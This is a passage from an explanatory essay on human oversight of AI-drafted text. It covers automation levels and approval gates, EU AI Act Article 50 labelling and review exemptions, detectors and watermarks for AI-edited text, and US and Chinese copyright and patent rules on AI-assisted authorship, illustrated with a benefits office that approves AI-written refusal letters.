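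A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would rarely interrupt people. Anthropic classified 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million as apparently irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. A refusal letter is the same kind of action, so the officer would still sign every one, but the AI would do all the reading and summarising beforehand without her approval.

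### What the levels are good for

Some specialists would give up the levels. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework for autonomous systems instead. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and describe the underlying model as "of questionable predictive value". Sheridan responds in his later book that the scale in the original paper was never intended as guidance for design.

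Shneiderman (2020) objects to treating human control and automation as opposite ends of a single scale, since a system can have a lot of both. A phone camera sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and can adjust it. The benefits office could similarly have the model link every sentence of its summary to a page in the file and list the documents it left out. The officer would have much more control, but the system would still be at level 5.

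The levels also describe what developers built, not what users do with it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded the autonomy levels of 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers, without testing how the agents behaved. That is a reasonable way to compare products, but it can't show whether a given user reads what she approves. Feng and colleagues themselves list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

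Defenders of the levels reply that designers and regulators need some shared scale, even a crude one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) points to the levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers already use. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to decide how strictly an organisation should govern an agent. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". An outside body would use these to state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings.

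Evaluators would assign the level by first letting the agent work alone, then adding human help until it performed well enough. This test partly undermines Feng and colleagues' aim of separating autonomy from ability, because a weak agent would get a lower level than a strong one with identical controls.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily improving safety. It would prefer that they consider whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also recommends that evaluators measure whether people detect errors and how well they intervene, not just whether an approval button exists.

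The comparison with driving suggests a more modest use for the levels. A car's level specifies whether the driver has to watch the road, and it stays the same if the driver neglects that duty by looking at a phone. A benefits office could similarly rule that no refusal may go out above level 5. An auditor could then check the software's settings to make sure that no letter leaves without a signature, but the settings would not show whether the officer had opened any of the files.

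## Telling AI-generated, AI-assisted and human-reviewed text apart

A reader outside the benefits office sees only the finished text and can't check the software's settings, as an auditor inside can. Lawmakers who want readers to know when a machine wrote something have to decide how much machine involvement calls for a notice, and whether human review makes the notice unnecessary. The European Union tried to settle both points in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

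Article 50 puts different duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer, such as a newspaper or a benefits office, uses a system under its own authority. An employee who works under the organisation's instructions is not a separate deployer, so the duty to label a text falls on the office, not the official who approves it. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

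### The categories the EU dropped

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers and deployers can comply with Article 50. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, the first draft of December 2025 required deployers to classify deepfakes and published text as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". A common EU icon would eventually have shown readers the category. The final Code, published on 10 June 2026, dropped this requirement. A publisher that has to label a text must now disclose that AI generated or manipulated it, but need not say which.

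The final Code keeps the distinction as an option. It offers three ready-made icons. Two show whether AI produced the whole text or only modified it, and the third is a plain version that leads to further information. Deployers can also use an equivalent label of their own. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a word such as "modified".

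Nobody seems to have published a specific reason for dropping the categories. Freshfields mentions only that the drafters took account of written feedback on both earlier drafts. Another European Commission question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes three rounds of consultation with more than 187 participants but doesn't explain the change.

Dropping them still leaves two distinctions to make under the Act. Providers must determine whether AI has done more than standard editing, and deployers whether a person has properly reviewed a text.

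### Where standard editing ends

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI output so that software can recognise it. For text, the mark is usually a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. The Code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

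Providers don't have to mark text if the AI only assisted with standard editing, or if it did not substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. Editing is no longer standard when it materially changes the content in ways that affect its "meaning, style or intent".

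The Commission exempts spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation, and transcripts of conversations. It requires a mark for summaries, and for paraphrasing or rewriting that goes beyond grammatical and minor stylistic correction. The number of changed words clearly doesn't determine whether a text needs a mark, because a translation replaces nearly every word and is exempt, while a summary can reuse much of the original's wording and still needs a mark.

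The line is less clear between polishing and paraphrasing. Minor polishing of style is exempt but a change of style is not, and the Commission leaves the difference to a case-by-case assessment. The same chatbot may correct one user's commas and write another user's essay, so a provider that wants to use the exemption needs software that judges each request. A cautious provider might mark everything instead, and then a notice that an official wrote herself and only had spell-checked would carry an AI watermark.

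Article 50(2) sets no minimum share of machine-written text either, since content that mixes human and AI material also counts. The refusal letter from the benefits case would need a mark because the model wrote it. The exemption does not depend on what the officer does with the letter afterwards.

### When review removes the label

Article 50(4) requires deployers to put a visible label on text that AI generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The refusal letter is private correspondence, so it needs no label, even if the officer signs it unread. A notice on the office's website about new rules for sickness benefit would need one, because public administration counts as a matter of public interest.

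The office can leave the label off if the notice has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. These conditions, which the Commission explains in paragraphs 133 to 138 of the guidelines, are stricter than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

Human review means that people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text, at minimum by checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has and uses the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. It is not enough to correct spelling, have an editorial policy, run an automated review or approve the text without engaging with its substance. If the benefits officer spent ninety seconds on the website notice and changed two words, as with the letter, the office would almost certainly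 have to label the notice.

If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates the text after the editor has signed off, the office must treat the result as AI-generated or manipulated. The Commission adds that any "substantive" AI intervention after the review voids the exemption. Asking a chatbot to make the approved notice friendlier would probably void it, while a late spell-check probably would not.

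Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including the review. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it, and the public should be able to easily find out who holds it and how to contact them.

One of the Commission's examples closely resembles draft-and-approve. AI writes a public safety warning, a public official approves it, and the agency distributes it under its own responsibility. This qualifies for the exemption. The example doesn't specify how closely the official read the warning, but the rule against cursory approval implies that a signature alone would not be enough. Articles that one AI system writes and another edits do not qualify if a human editor then checks only the grammar. A self-published, AI-written book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed does not qualify either.

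This is close to the view that the human's final approval settles the matter, but it also requires the human to have examined the text first. How much of the text the AI wrote makes no difference. A newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it properly, but it must label a reporter's own article if AI rewrote parts of it and nobody reviewed the result.

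A good argument for this is that a reader deciding whether to believe an article on a disease benefits more from knowing that someone checked the facts than from knowing who wrote the sentences. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a person or written by AI and reviewed. Review also removes only the visible label, not the provider's watermark, so a detection tool may find an AI mark in an article that its publisher was entitled to leave unlabelled.

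### Checking that a review took place

Under the final Code, deployers must identify who holds editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews. Freshfields points out that they expressly do not have to record the review of each text. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. An authority that asks about a particular article may therefore find a description of the publisher's procedure but no record of that article's review.

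The authority could still look for signs that the review procedure is impossible. If a website publishes 120 AI-written articles a day and its only editor works eight hours, the editor has four minutes for each article, including fact-checking. The authority could also ask the responsible person how the site verified a particular claim, or count the errors in a sample of articles. These checks would expose a publisher that never reviews anything, but probably not one that skipped a review on a busy day. An article without errors is weak evidence of human review, since the AI may have made no mistakes.

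Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, expects more. It says the exemption may apply where an identifiable person proofreads and validates the text, can amend or reject what the AI proposed, and leaves these interventions traceable. A bill would make ALIA the authority that monitors these rules in Luxembourg, and a publisher there would struggle to show traceable interventions without keeping some record. But if the record is only a box marked "reviewed", an editor can tick it without reading the text, just as they could sign without reading it.

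California uses a similar exemption for private messages. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law does not cover messages about appointments and bills.

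The EU exemption requires relevant knowledge and a party with editorial responsibility, and the Commission lists checks that are too shallow to count. California's exemption requires a licence, which is much easier to verify than knowledge, but the state has no similar list. A nurse who skims an AI message about a test result and sends it has arguably read and reviewed it. The clinic's software could log when she opened the draft and when she sent it. A gap of three seconds would be good evidence that she did not read a long message, but she could also leave the draft open for three minutes without reading it.

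### Estimating how much AI changed

If the records are thin, the text itself might help. Older detectors were built to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so they don't suit a text that both worked on. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. In the first, a person writes one paragraph and AI writes the next, so there is a boundary to find. The second kind results when AI paraphrases a paragraph that a person wrote. The ideas and the wording are then entangled in every sentence, and there is no correct answer as to who wrote a given word.

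For this entangled kind of text, EditLens estimates how much AI has changed the human original. It has to work without access to the original, so Thai and colleagues trained it on texts for which they had both versions. They took human writing from before 2022, including reviews, news and stories, and had three commercial models edit it with instructions such as "Make this more formal". They then measured the size of each edit. One measure converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between the lists.

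They also needed cut-offs. They treated distances up to 0.03 as human writing, after looking through examples and judging which edits were so small that "the authorship is still entirely human". From 0.15 upwards they treated the text as fully AI-generated, because that value best separated the heaviest edits from texts AI had written from scratch. Distances in between became a score:

score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

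An edit with a distance of 0.09 would therefore score 0.5. The scale is continuous, which fits the view that human and machine roles differ in degree. But Thai and colleagues chose the point at which a text stops being human, much as a regulator would.

Three people with long experience of AI writing compared pairs of edits to 100 texts and chose the heavier edit in each pair. Their choices broadly agreed with the distance measure. Excluding ties, agreement among the three people and the measure was 0.67 out of a possible 1.

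On new texts, the best version of EditLens sorted 90.2% correctly into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. GPTZero, a commercial detector that also has a mixed category, sorted 74.7% correctly. EditLens performed somewhat worse on emails and on text from one AI model, neither of which was in its training data. Three of the four people who developed EditLens work at Pangram Labs, which makes detectors, so outside tests are useful.

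Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, ran a much larger test at Boston University. They used three open models to edit each of 980 human texts in 279 ways, producing 273,420 edited texts. A smaller version of EditLens classed 67.8% of these as edited, 27.0% as AI-generated and 5.2% as human.

The share of AI-edited texts a detector catches depends on how many false accusations one accepts. In a smaller balanced test, EditLens caught 91.2% of the edited texts when the cut-off was set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, and 76.0% when it was set to wrongly flag 1%. If an authority screened 1,000 notices written without AI and 100 edited by AI, the 5% setting would flag about 91 of the edited notices and 50 of the others, so more than a third of the flagged notices would be false alarms.

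Shan and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on 14 measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary and sentence length, was better than EditLens at telling edited text from generated text. When one text of each kind was picked at random, the simple classifier gave the generated one the higher score 98% of the time, compared with 85% for EditLens. EditLens was better at telling human text from edited text, scoring 97% on the same measure, compared with 80% for the simple classifier.

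Text that AI writes from scratch tends to have a more varied vocabulary and more even word frequencies than human text. AI editing increased variety only slightly and made word frequencies less even. AI-assisted text may therefore be a separate category rather than a midpoint between human and AI-generated text, at least for the three models in this test.

A single score also doesn't show where the changes are. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) score each word instead. They multiply the share of words that AI has affected by the average intensity of the changes to those words. If AI lightly alters 80% of a notice, with an average intensity of 0.25, the result is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if AI completely rewrites 20% of the notice, with an intensity of 1. An editor would want to know which had happened, because the fully rewritten fifth could include the rule on who qualifies.

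MixDetect is fairly good at finding the words that AI edited. Given one edited and one unedited word at random, it ranks them correctly 88.5% of the time. It is much weaker at judging how far AI changed a word. Among words that AI had substituted for others, the correlation between the estimated and actual degree of change was only 0.384.

Neither detector is much use for finding omissions. Bao and colleagues give no score to deleted words, because those words no longer appear in the edited text. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used for training also counts a text as unchanged if AI only cut passages from it. The missing doctor's note in the benefits case, which was the most serious fault in the summary, is an omission of this kind.

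These scores also don't measure review. When Thai and colleagues tested AI texts that human experts had edited, the score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. An approver who rewrites an AI draft in her own words therefore makes it look more human whether or not she checks any facts, while one who confirms that every sentence is correct and changes nothing leaves the score where it was.

### A watermark that records the AI's role

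Detectors like EditLens have to estimate the model's role from the finished text. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step method in which the model records its role while it writes.

1. The model classifies the user's request as assistive (editing given content) or creative (generating content about a given concept).
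2. Each role has its own list containing a random half of the model's vocabulary. While writing, the model slightly favours tokens on the list for the role it has identified.
3. A checker with access to the lists counts how many tokens in a text come from each one. If neither count is higher than chance would explain, it classes the text as human. Otherwise it picks the role with the stronger evidence.

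The third step is an ordinary significance test. In an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens, about 100 should come from any given list, and the count will usually be within about seven of that. If 130 come from the assistive list, the probability of that happening by chance is well below one in ten thousand, and the checker can conclude that AI edited the text.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, news articles, Wikipedia entries and scientific abstracts, with 1,000 samples of each. With a version of Meta's Llama 3, the checker distinguished assistive from creative text with 98% accuracy, compared with 85% for the best of five ordinary detectors. Those detectors were designed to separate human from machine text, so the comparison slightly favors the watermark. With the older GPT-2, the gap was only two points, 80% to 78%. In the harder task of sorting texts into human, assistive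 and creative, the method was about 90% accurate with Llama and 86% with GPT-2.

Both models are tiny by current standards. The Llama results suggest that a model that understands requests better also marks them better, so larger models might do well. However, the method works only if the company that runs the model cooperates, and paraphrasing the text with a different model weakens the mark, particularly when most of the sentences change.

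The watermark also records what the user asked for, which may differ from what the AI did. If an official pastes in three rough lines and asks the model to "improve" them, the model may return a page of new material marked as assistance. If she gives it ten pages of her own notes and asks it to "draft" a notice, the result will probably be marked as creative, although all the content is hers.

### One notice, six kinds of edit

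Suppose an official at the benefits office has written a 600-word website notice explaining the new sickness benefit rules. She could ask AI for anything from a spelling check to a completely new text. The table compares how each kind of help would fare. The EditLens figures, from Shan and colleagues, show the share of texts classed as human, edited and AI-generated after the type of edit most similar to each kind of help.

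| What the AI does | Provider's mark under Article 50(2) | EditLens: human / edited / generated | Role watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | No | 41.7% / 57.3% / 1.1% | Assistive |
| Makes the sentences flow better | Probably not, if minor | 4.3% / 71.6% / 24.1% | Assistive |
| Paraphrases every sentence | Probably | 4.7% / 75.2% / 20.1% | Assistive |
| Reorganises the notice | Probably | 3.5% / 61.9% / 34.6% | Assistive |
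| Summarises it in 200 words | Yes | No comparable figure | Assistive |
| Writes a new notice from a one-line request | Yes | Not an edit | Creative |

The Commission's guidelines draw the line somewhere between improving flow and paraphrasing. The role watermark draws it much later, just before the last row, because Chang and colleagues count summarising as assistance, whereas the Commission lists summaries among the changes that require a mark. A provider therefore could not use the assistive label to prove that it was entitled to leave a text unmarked.

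EditLens's classifications don't change sharply at any row. It classed more than half of the texts with corrected grammar as edited, which is literally accurate, but the law exempts that kind of editing. Some of those corrections were probably heavy, since Shan and colleagues asked the models to change 30%, 50% or 70% of each text regardless of the instruction. Among all texts with less than a fifth of their words changed, EditLens classed 58% as human and 42% as edited. Among those with more than 80% of their words changed, it classed half as edited rather than generated.

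The row for summaries has no figure because Shan and colleagues did not test them separately. Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on nine of the ready-made commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant. Text produced with "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" received the highest scores, and text produced with "Fix any mistakes" received the lowest. The EditLens result for summaries is therefore consistent with the Commission's position rather than with the watermark result.

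The choice of model also affects how a text is classed. EditLens classed 40.4% of the texts edited by Llama as AI-generated, but only 11.5% of those edited by OpenAI's GPT-OSS, although both models had received the same texts and instructions. If the benefits office changed its supplier, its notices could be classed differently even though its staff worked as before.

None of these breaks determines whether a notice needs a visible label. If a knowledgeable official checks the facts in the finished notice and the office takes editorial responsibility, no row of the table requires a label. Without that review, the lower rows clearly require one. The top row is less certain, because Article 50(4) has no exception for standard editing. A label would be required there only if correcting the spelling makes a text "manipulated", which would be a strange reading of the word.

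A very small edit can be the most important one. Suppose the official writes that claimants "may" send a doctor's note, and the AI changes this to "must" while correcting her commas. Only one word in 600 has a new meaning, so a detector would have little to find, and the watermark would record assistance. But the edit changes what the office requires of sick people, so it goes beyond standard editing under the Commission's definition. An official who knows the rules could catch the change by reading the notice properly. If she changed the word back, the published sentence would be identical to the one she first wrote.

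## When a person who prompts, selects or edits is the author

An editor who properly checks an AI-written article can free the publisher from the EU's labelling duty, but checking doesn't make the editor its author. Copyright authorship depends on who created the wording or the image, and in the United States the creator must be human. If AI wrote the whole article and the editor changed nothing, the article probably has no author under US law, and anyone may copy it.

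### The human authorship rule

Copyright protects the expression in a work, meaning its particular words, lines or colours, but not the underlying ideas. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that a slight amount of creativity is enough for protection, but that hard work alone is not.

In 1884, a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued before the US Supreme Court that the photograph had no author because a camera had made it. The court disagreed, because the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies and arranged the light. Using a machine therefore doesn't rule out authorship. The argument about AI is over whether writing a prompt is similar enough to what Sarony did to make someone an author.

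*Thaler v. Perlmutter* did not decide whether a person who prompts, selects or edits AI output is its author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register an image and named his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The US Copyright Office, headed by Shira Perlmutter, refused. A trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did an appeals court in March 2025. The appeals judges pointed to provisions that make little sense for a machine: copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow or children, and an application has to give the author's nationality or domicile.

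On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The ruling is narrower than that title suggests, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously. According to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), it is settled that AI cannot be the author, but how far a person can claim a work made with AI is still an open question.

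### Why prompts alone are not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make the user an author. In the Office's view, a prompt is an instruction that conveys an idea, and the AI system determines how to express it.

To illustrate this, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with detailed directions for lighting and composition. The picture matched some of the instructions but not others, such as the request for highly detailed wood. Gemini also supplied the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and gave it a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

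The legal reasoning comes from disputes over commissioned work. In one case, a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. In another, a man who gave a printer detailed instructions for combining a set of maps was the author of the result, because the printer only carried out his expression mechanically. A prompt could make someone an author if AI ever worked like that printer. The Office left this possibility open, but added that systems that automatically rewrite prompts could instead reduce users' control.

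Getting different pictures from one prompt is good evidence that the prompt did not determine the expression. But getting the same picture each time doesn't show that the prompt did determine it. Some image generators let users fix the random starting point, so that the same prompt returns nearly the same picture every time. A user who did this and asked for a cat without naming a breed would get the same cat again, but would still not have chosen its breed.

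The Office also thinks that revising a prompt many times doesn't make someone the author. It compares this to "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. National Law Review objects that many artists work in much the same way, such as Jackson Pollock, who let paint fall on the canvas. The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body.

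The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag draw the line elsewhere. They told the Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Office does not deny that a long prompt can contain creative writing, and the prompt itself may qualify for copyright, but owning the prompt doesn't give the user any rights in the picture.

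None of this affects people who use AI only for help. A novelist who asks a chatbot for an outline and then writes the book herself is its author. The Office bases the distinction on how a person uses the system, so the same chatbot can assist one user and do the creative work for another.

### 624 prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image Jason Allen made by extensively prompting the image generator Midjourney. It won first place in digital art at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen's application for copyright registration didn't mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it.

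Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images. He asked for variations on one of them, accepted a result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He refused to disclose his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He wanted to register the whole picture, so the Office refused, and he sued in September 2024. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports his argument that nobody could call a prizewinning picture "garden variety". In *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office replies that it never doubted the picture's creativity. It objects that most of the creative expression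 came from Midjourney.

Allen also relies on a 1951 ruling about engravings, in which the judges suggested that if a clap of thunder made a copyist's hand slip, he could adopt the accidental result as his own. The Office answers that the slip would still come from the copyist's own hand, whereas Allen wants to adopt expression that he did not produce. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. The Office also says that supplying ideas, delegating the creation and "approving the result is not enough", which applies to anyone who signs off an AI draft.

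These are one side's arguments, and the court may reject them. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, but the case was still undecided when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on 7 July. The Copyright Office argues that even if Allen wins, the judge can only tell it to reconsider the application. It also says the case does not concern image models released since early 2025, which let users revise a picture step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept a whole image or try again, so the ruling may not settle much for people who use current tools.

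### Choosing one picture and arranging several

The Office holds that choosing a single output is not a creative act, but choosing and arranging several can be, just as the editor of an anthology can own the arrangement without owning the poems. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose creator, Kris Kashtanova, used Midjourney for the pictures. In 2023 the Office limited the registration to Kashtanova's text and the way the comic combined text and pictures. It excluded the individual images, even though Kashtanova described entering "hundreds or thousands" of prompts.

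The registration of *A Single Piece of American Cheese* extended this reasoning to a single picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, started from a generated image and edited it by inpainting. He marked a region, wrote a prompt for it, chose among the results and moved on to another region, about 35 times. The Office first refused to register the picture. After Invoke supplied a time-lapse video of the process, the Office registered it on 30 January 2025, the day after publishing its report. The registration covers how Keirsey selected, coordinated and arranged the AI material. It doesn't cover the pieces themselves, so someone else could probably reuse one fragment but not the whole composition.

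It is fair to ask why 35 rounds of prompting and choosing succeeded where 624 had failed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025), a blog post on the Copyright Office's report, welcomes the Office's position on arranging AI material but disputes that selecting and editing can be separated from repeated prompting.

The cases differ, though, because Keirsey's choices stayed in the picture where he put them, while no part of the images Allen rejected remained in his. The Copyright Office notes that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. But they presumably affected Allen, who says he refined his idea more than 600 times. If so, they shaped the final picture through his judgement, which the Office does not count as control over expression.

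### When the parts cannot be separated

People who edit AI output can own what they add, if it is creative enough. A journalist who rewrites half of an AI draft in her own words has a claim to that half, but a benefits officer who changes two words in a refusal letter almost certainly has no claim to any of it.

A person can also contribute before the AI generates anything. For another work, Kashtanova gave an AI system a hand-drawn face with roses and asked for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman". The outline of the face, the stems and the four leaves from the drawing remained recognisable in the output. In March 2023 the Office registered the human expression that was "clearly perceptible" and "separable from the non-human expression". The claim did not cover the lighting, shadows and realistic lips that the AI added.

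Ankit Sahni similarly used an AI tool to repaint his own photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the image in December 2023 because, according to Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025), nobody could separate the human photograph from the AI's output. Kashtanova, by contrast, could point to lines in the result that were still recognisably human.

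The same problem arises with text. If AI paraphrases every sentence of a manual that a person wrote, the result is the entangled text that Thai and colleagues describe. Copyright still covers the original manual and any of it that remains recognisable in the new version.

The US Copyright Office asks for only a brief disclaimer of the AI-generated material in a mixed text. Applicants don't have to sort the text word by word, list the tools they used or estimate proportions. This makes mixed works easier to register, and a film with AI special effects can have copyright as a whole even though the effects alone cannot. But the Office can also register a work before anyone has determined which parts are human and which are AI. If a competitor later copies three paragraphs of a registered manual, a judge may have to work out whose expression they contain.

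### A prompted portrait in Beijing

A Chinese court has reached the opposite result on prompts. In *Li v. Liu*, which the Beijing Internet Court decided in November 2023, Li had used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and Liu had published it online without permission. The court found that Li had made personal, creative choices through his prompts, settings and successive adjustments. It treated the model as his tool, recognised him as the author, and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan.

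Even after the ruling, Chinese courts do not protect every prompted picture. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused protection for images of butterfly-shaped chairs because the woman who created the images could not adequately document how she had made them. Allen's secrecy about his prompts might have hurt his case there too.

In 1988, long before generative AI, British lawmakers decided that when a computer generates a work with no human author, the person who makes the arrangements necessary for its creation is treated as its author. Under this rule, no one has to find human expression in the work, although people can still disagree about who made the arrangements.

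### Who conceived the invention

US patent law defines an inventor as someone who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in their own mind. Thaler also brought a patent test case, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. In 2022 the appeals court for patents held that only a human being can be an inventor.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance on inventions made with AI's help. It adapted the Pannu factors, a test courts use for joint inventors, and required a significant contribution from each person named as an inventor. Designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be enough, but giving the AI a problem was not, and recognising that its answer was useful was not necessarily enough.

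The agency withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Its replacement treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment or research databases, and keeps the Pannu factors only for disputes over which of several people are joint inventors. If one person works with AI, the question is whether that person conceived the invention.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for molecules that block a certain enzyme. It proposes a hundred, she tests three, and she applies for a patent on the one that works. Under the earlier guidance, she could have argued that her prompt or her experiments were a significant contribution. The new guidance requires her to have had a definite idea of the molecule. She has one after reading the AI's list, but a rival could argue that she learned the idea rather than conceived it, and the new guidance doesn't resolve this. Examiners normally presume that an application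 names the true inventors, so the question is more likely to come up in a lawsuit over a valuable patent.

The two agencies therefore use the word "tool" differently. The Copyright Office looks at what the AI did in each case, and stops calling the AI a mere tool once it makes the expressive choices. The Patent Office calls AI a tool from the start, so it doesn't need to measure how much the AI contributed.

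### Control over expression, or reasons for it

The Copyright Office bases its position on a view of authorship as control, in which an author both conceives a work and determines its form. The legal scholars Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom the Office cites, warn that if people could become authors merely by adopting a finished result, copyright would in effect give them rights in ideas.

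Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, ties authorship to reasons and judgement instead. A person can leave nearly all the execution to AI and still have a claim to the work, if her reasons shaped how it developed. Those reasons need not exist at the start, since people often discover what they want by reacting to what they see. Cao sets four conditions:

1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
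2. She considers those changes and accepts or rejects them, even if she can't put them fully into words.
3. The changes make a difference to what happens next.
4. She can refuse the direction the system favours and start one that it did not offer.

Someone must also understand what the AI did and be able to answer for the important choices.

Suppose two illustrators each reject 200 AI pictures of a heron and keep the next one unaltered. The first enters the same prompt every time and stops when she sees a picture she likes. The second finds the early pictures too pretty and realises that the bird should look hungry. She rewrites the prompt to ask for a frozen pond, and rejects pictures whenever the model returns to a glossy style.

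On the control account, neither illustrator is the author, because the model determined the feathers, the pose and the composition. The law professor Daniel Gervais compares such a user to someone who goes to a gallery wanting an elephant at sunset and finds a painting that fits. On Cao's account, the first illustrator fails the third condition, since none of her 200 rejections changed what she asked for next. The second meets all four conditions if her new prompts changed the pictures. Cao doesn't consider the conditions sufficient for authorship, but meeting them gives her a much better claim.

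The two illustrators could end up with the same picture of a heron, so the picture can't show how each of them made it. Their prompt histories would help, because one repeats a single line and the other changes course. But software can rewrite prompts automatically, and an articulate illustrator can invent her reasons afterwards. Cao proposes asking whether the work would have developed differently if her reasons had been different. That is the right question, but a prompt history can rarely answer it with certainty, and Cao offers the account as a way for creators to examine themselves, not as a test for courts.

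The control account is easier to apply, since an official can compare a prompt with a picture. But it treats the two illustrators alike, although only one of them exercised much judgement. It also gives little guidance on who should be responsible for a work. Like the authorship rules of scientific journals, Selenium's rule "You are the author" assigns responsibility, so a contributor can be responsible for AI-written code that nobody owns.

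Cao's account fits poorly with how authorship normally works between an art director and a human illustrator. A director who sends back 200 sketches, with better reasons each time, could meet all four conditions, yet the illustrator drew the heron and would normally be its author. If AI replaces the illustrator, either the director becomes the author or the picture has none. The Beijing court's reasoning favours treating the director as the author, while the Copyright Office's favours saying there is no author. The Copyright Office's answer is more consistent, because the director did the same work both times, but it gives her no copyright in the heron, only credit for her judgement.

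## When approving a draft counts as making the decision

A person can make a decision without being the author of the text that announces it. The benefits officer has no copyright in the refusal letter, but most people would still say that she refused the claim. The usual argument for this has three premises.

1. No letter takes effect until the officer approves it.
2. She could have refused to approve it, or changed it.
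3. Whoever has the last say and the power to refuse makes the decision.

If all three are true, the officer made the decision, whoever or whatever wrote the letter.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) compare a required signature to a gate, because nothing gets through until someone signs. When a person can only veto, the process continues unless they step in. On this account, levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale differ in kind, although the scale presents them as neighbouring steps. The signature of an officer who signs letters unread is just as necessary as that of one who reads every file.

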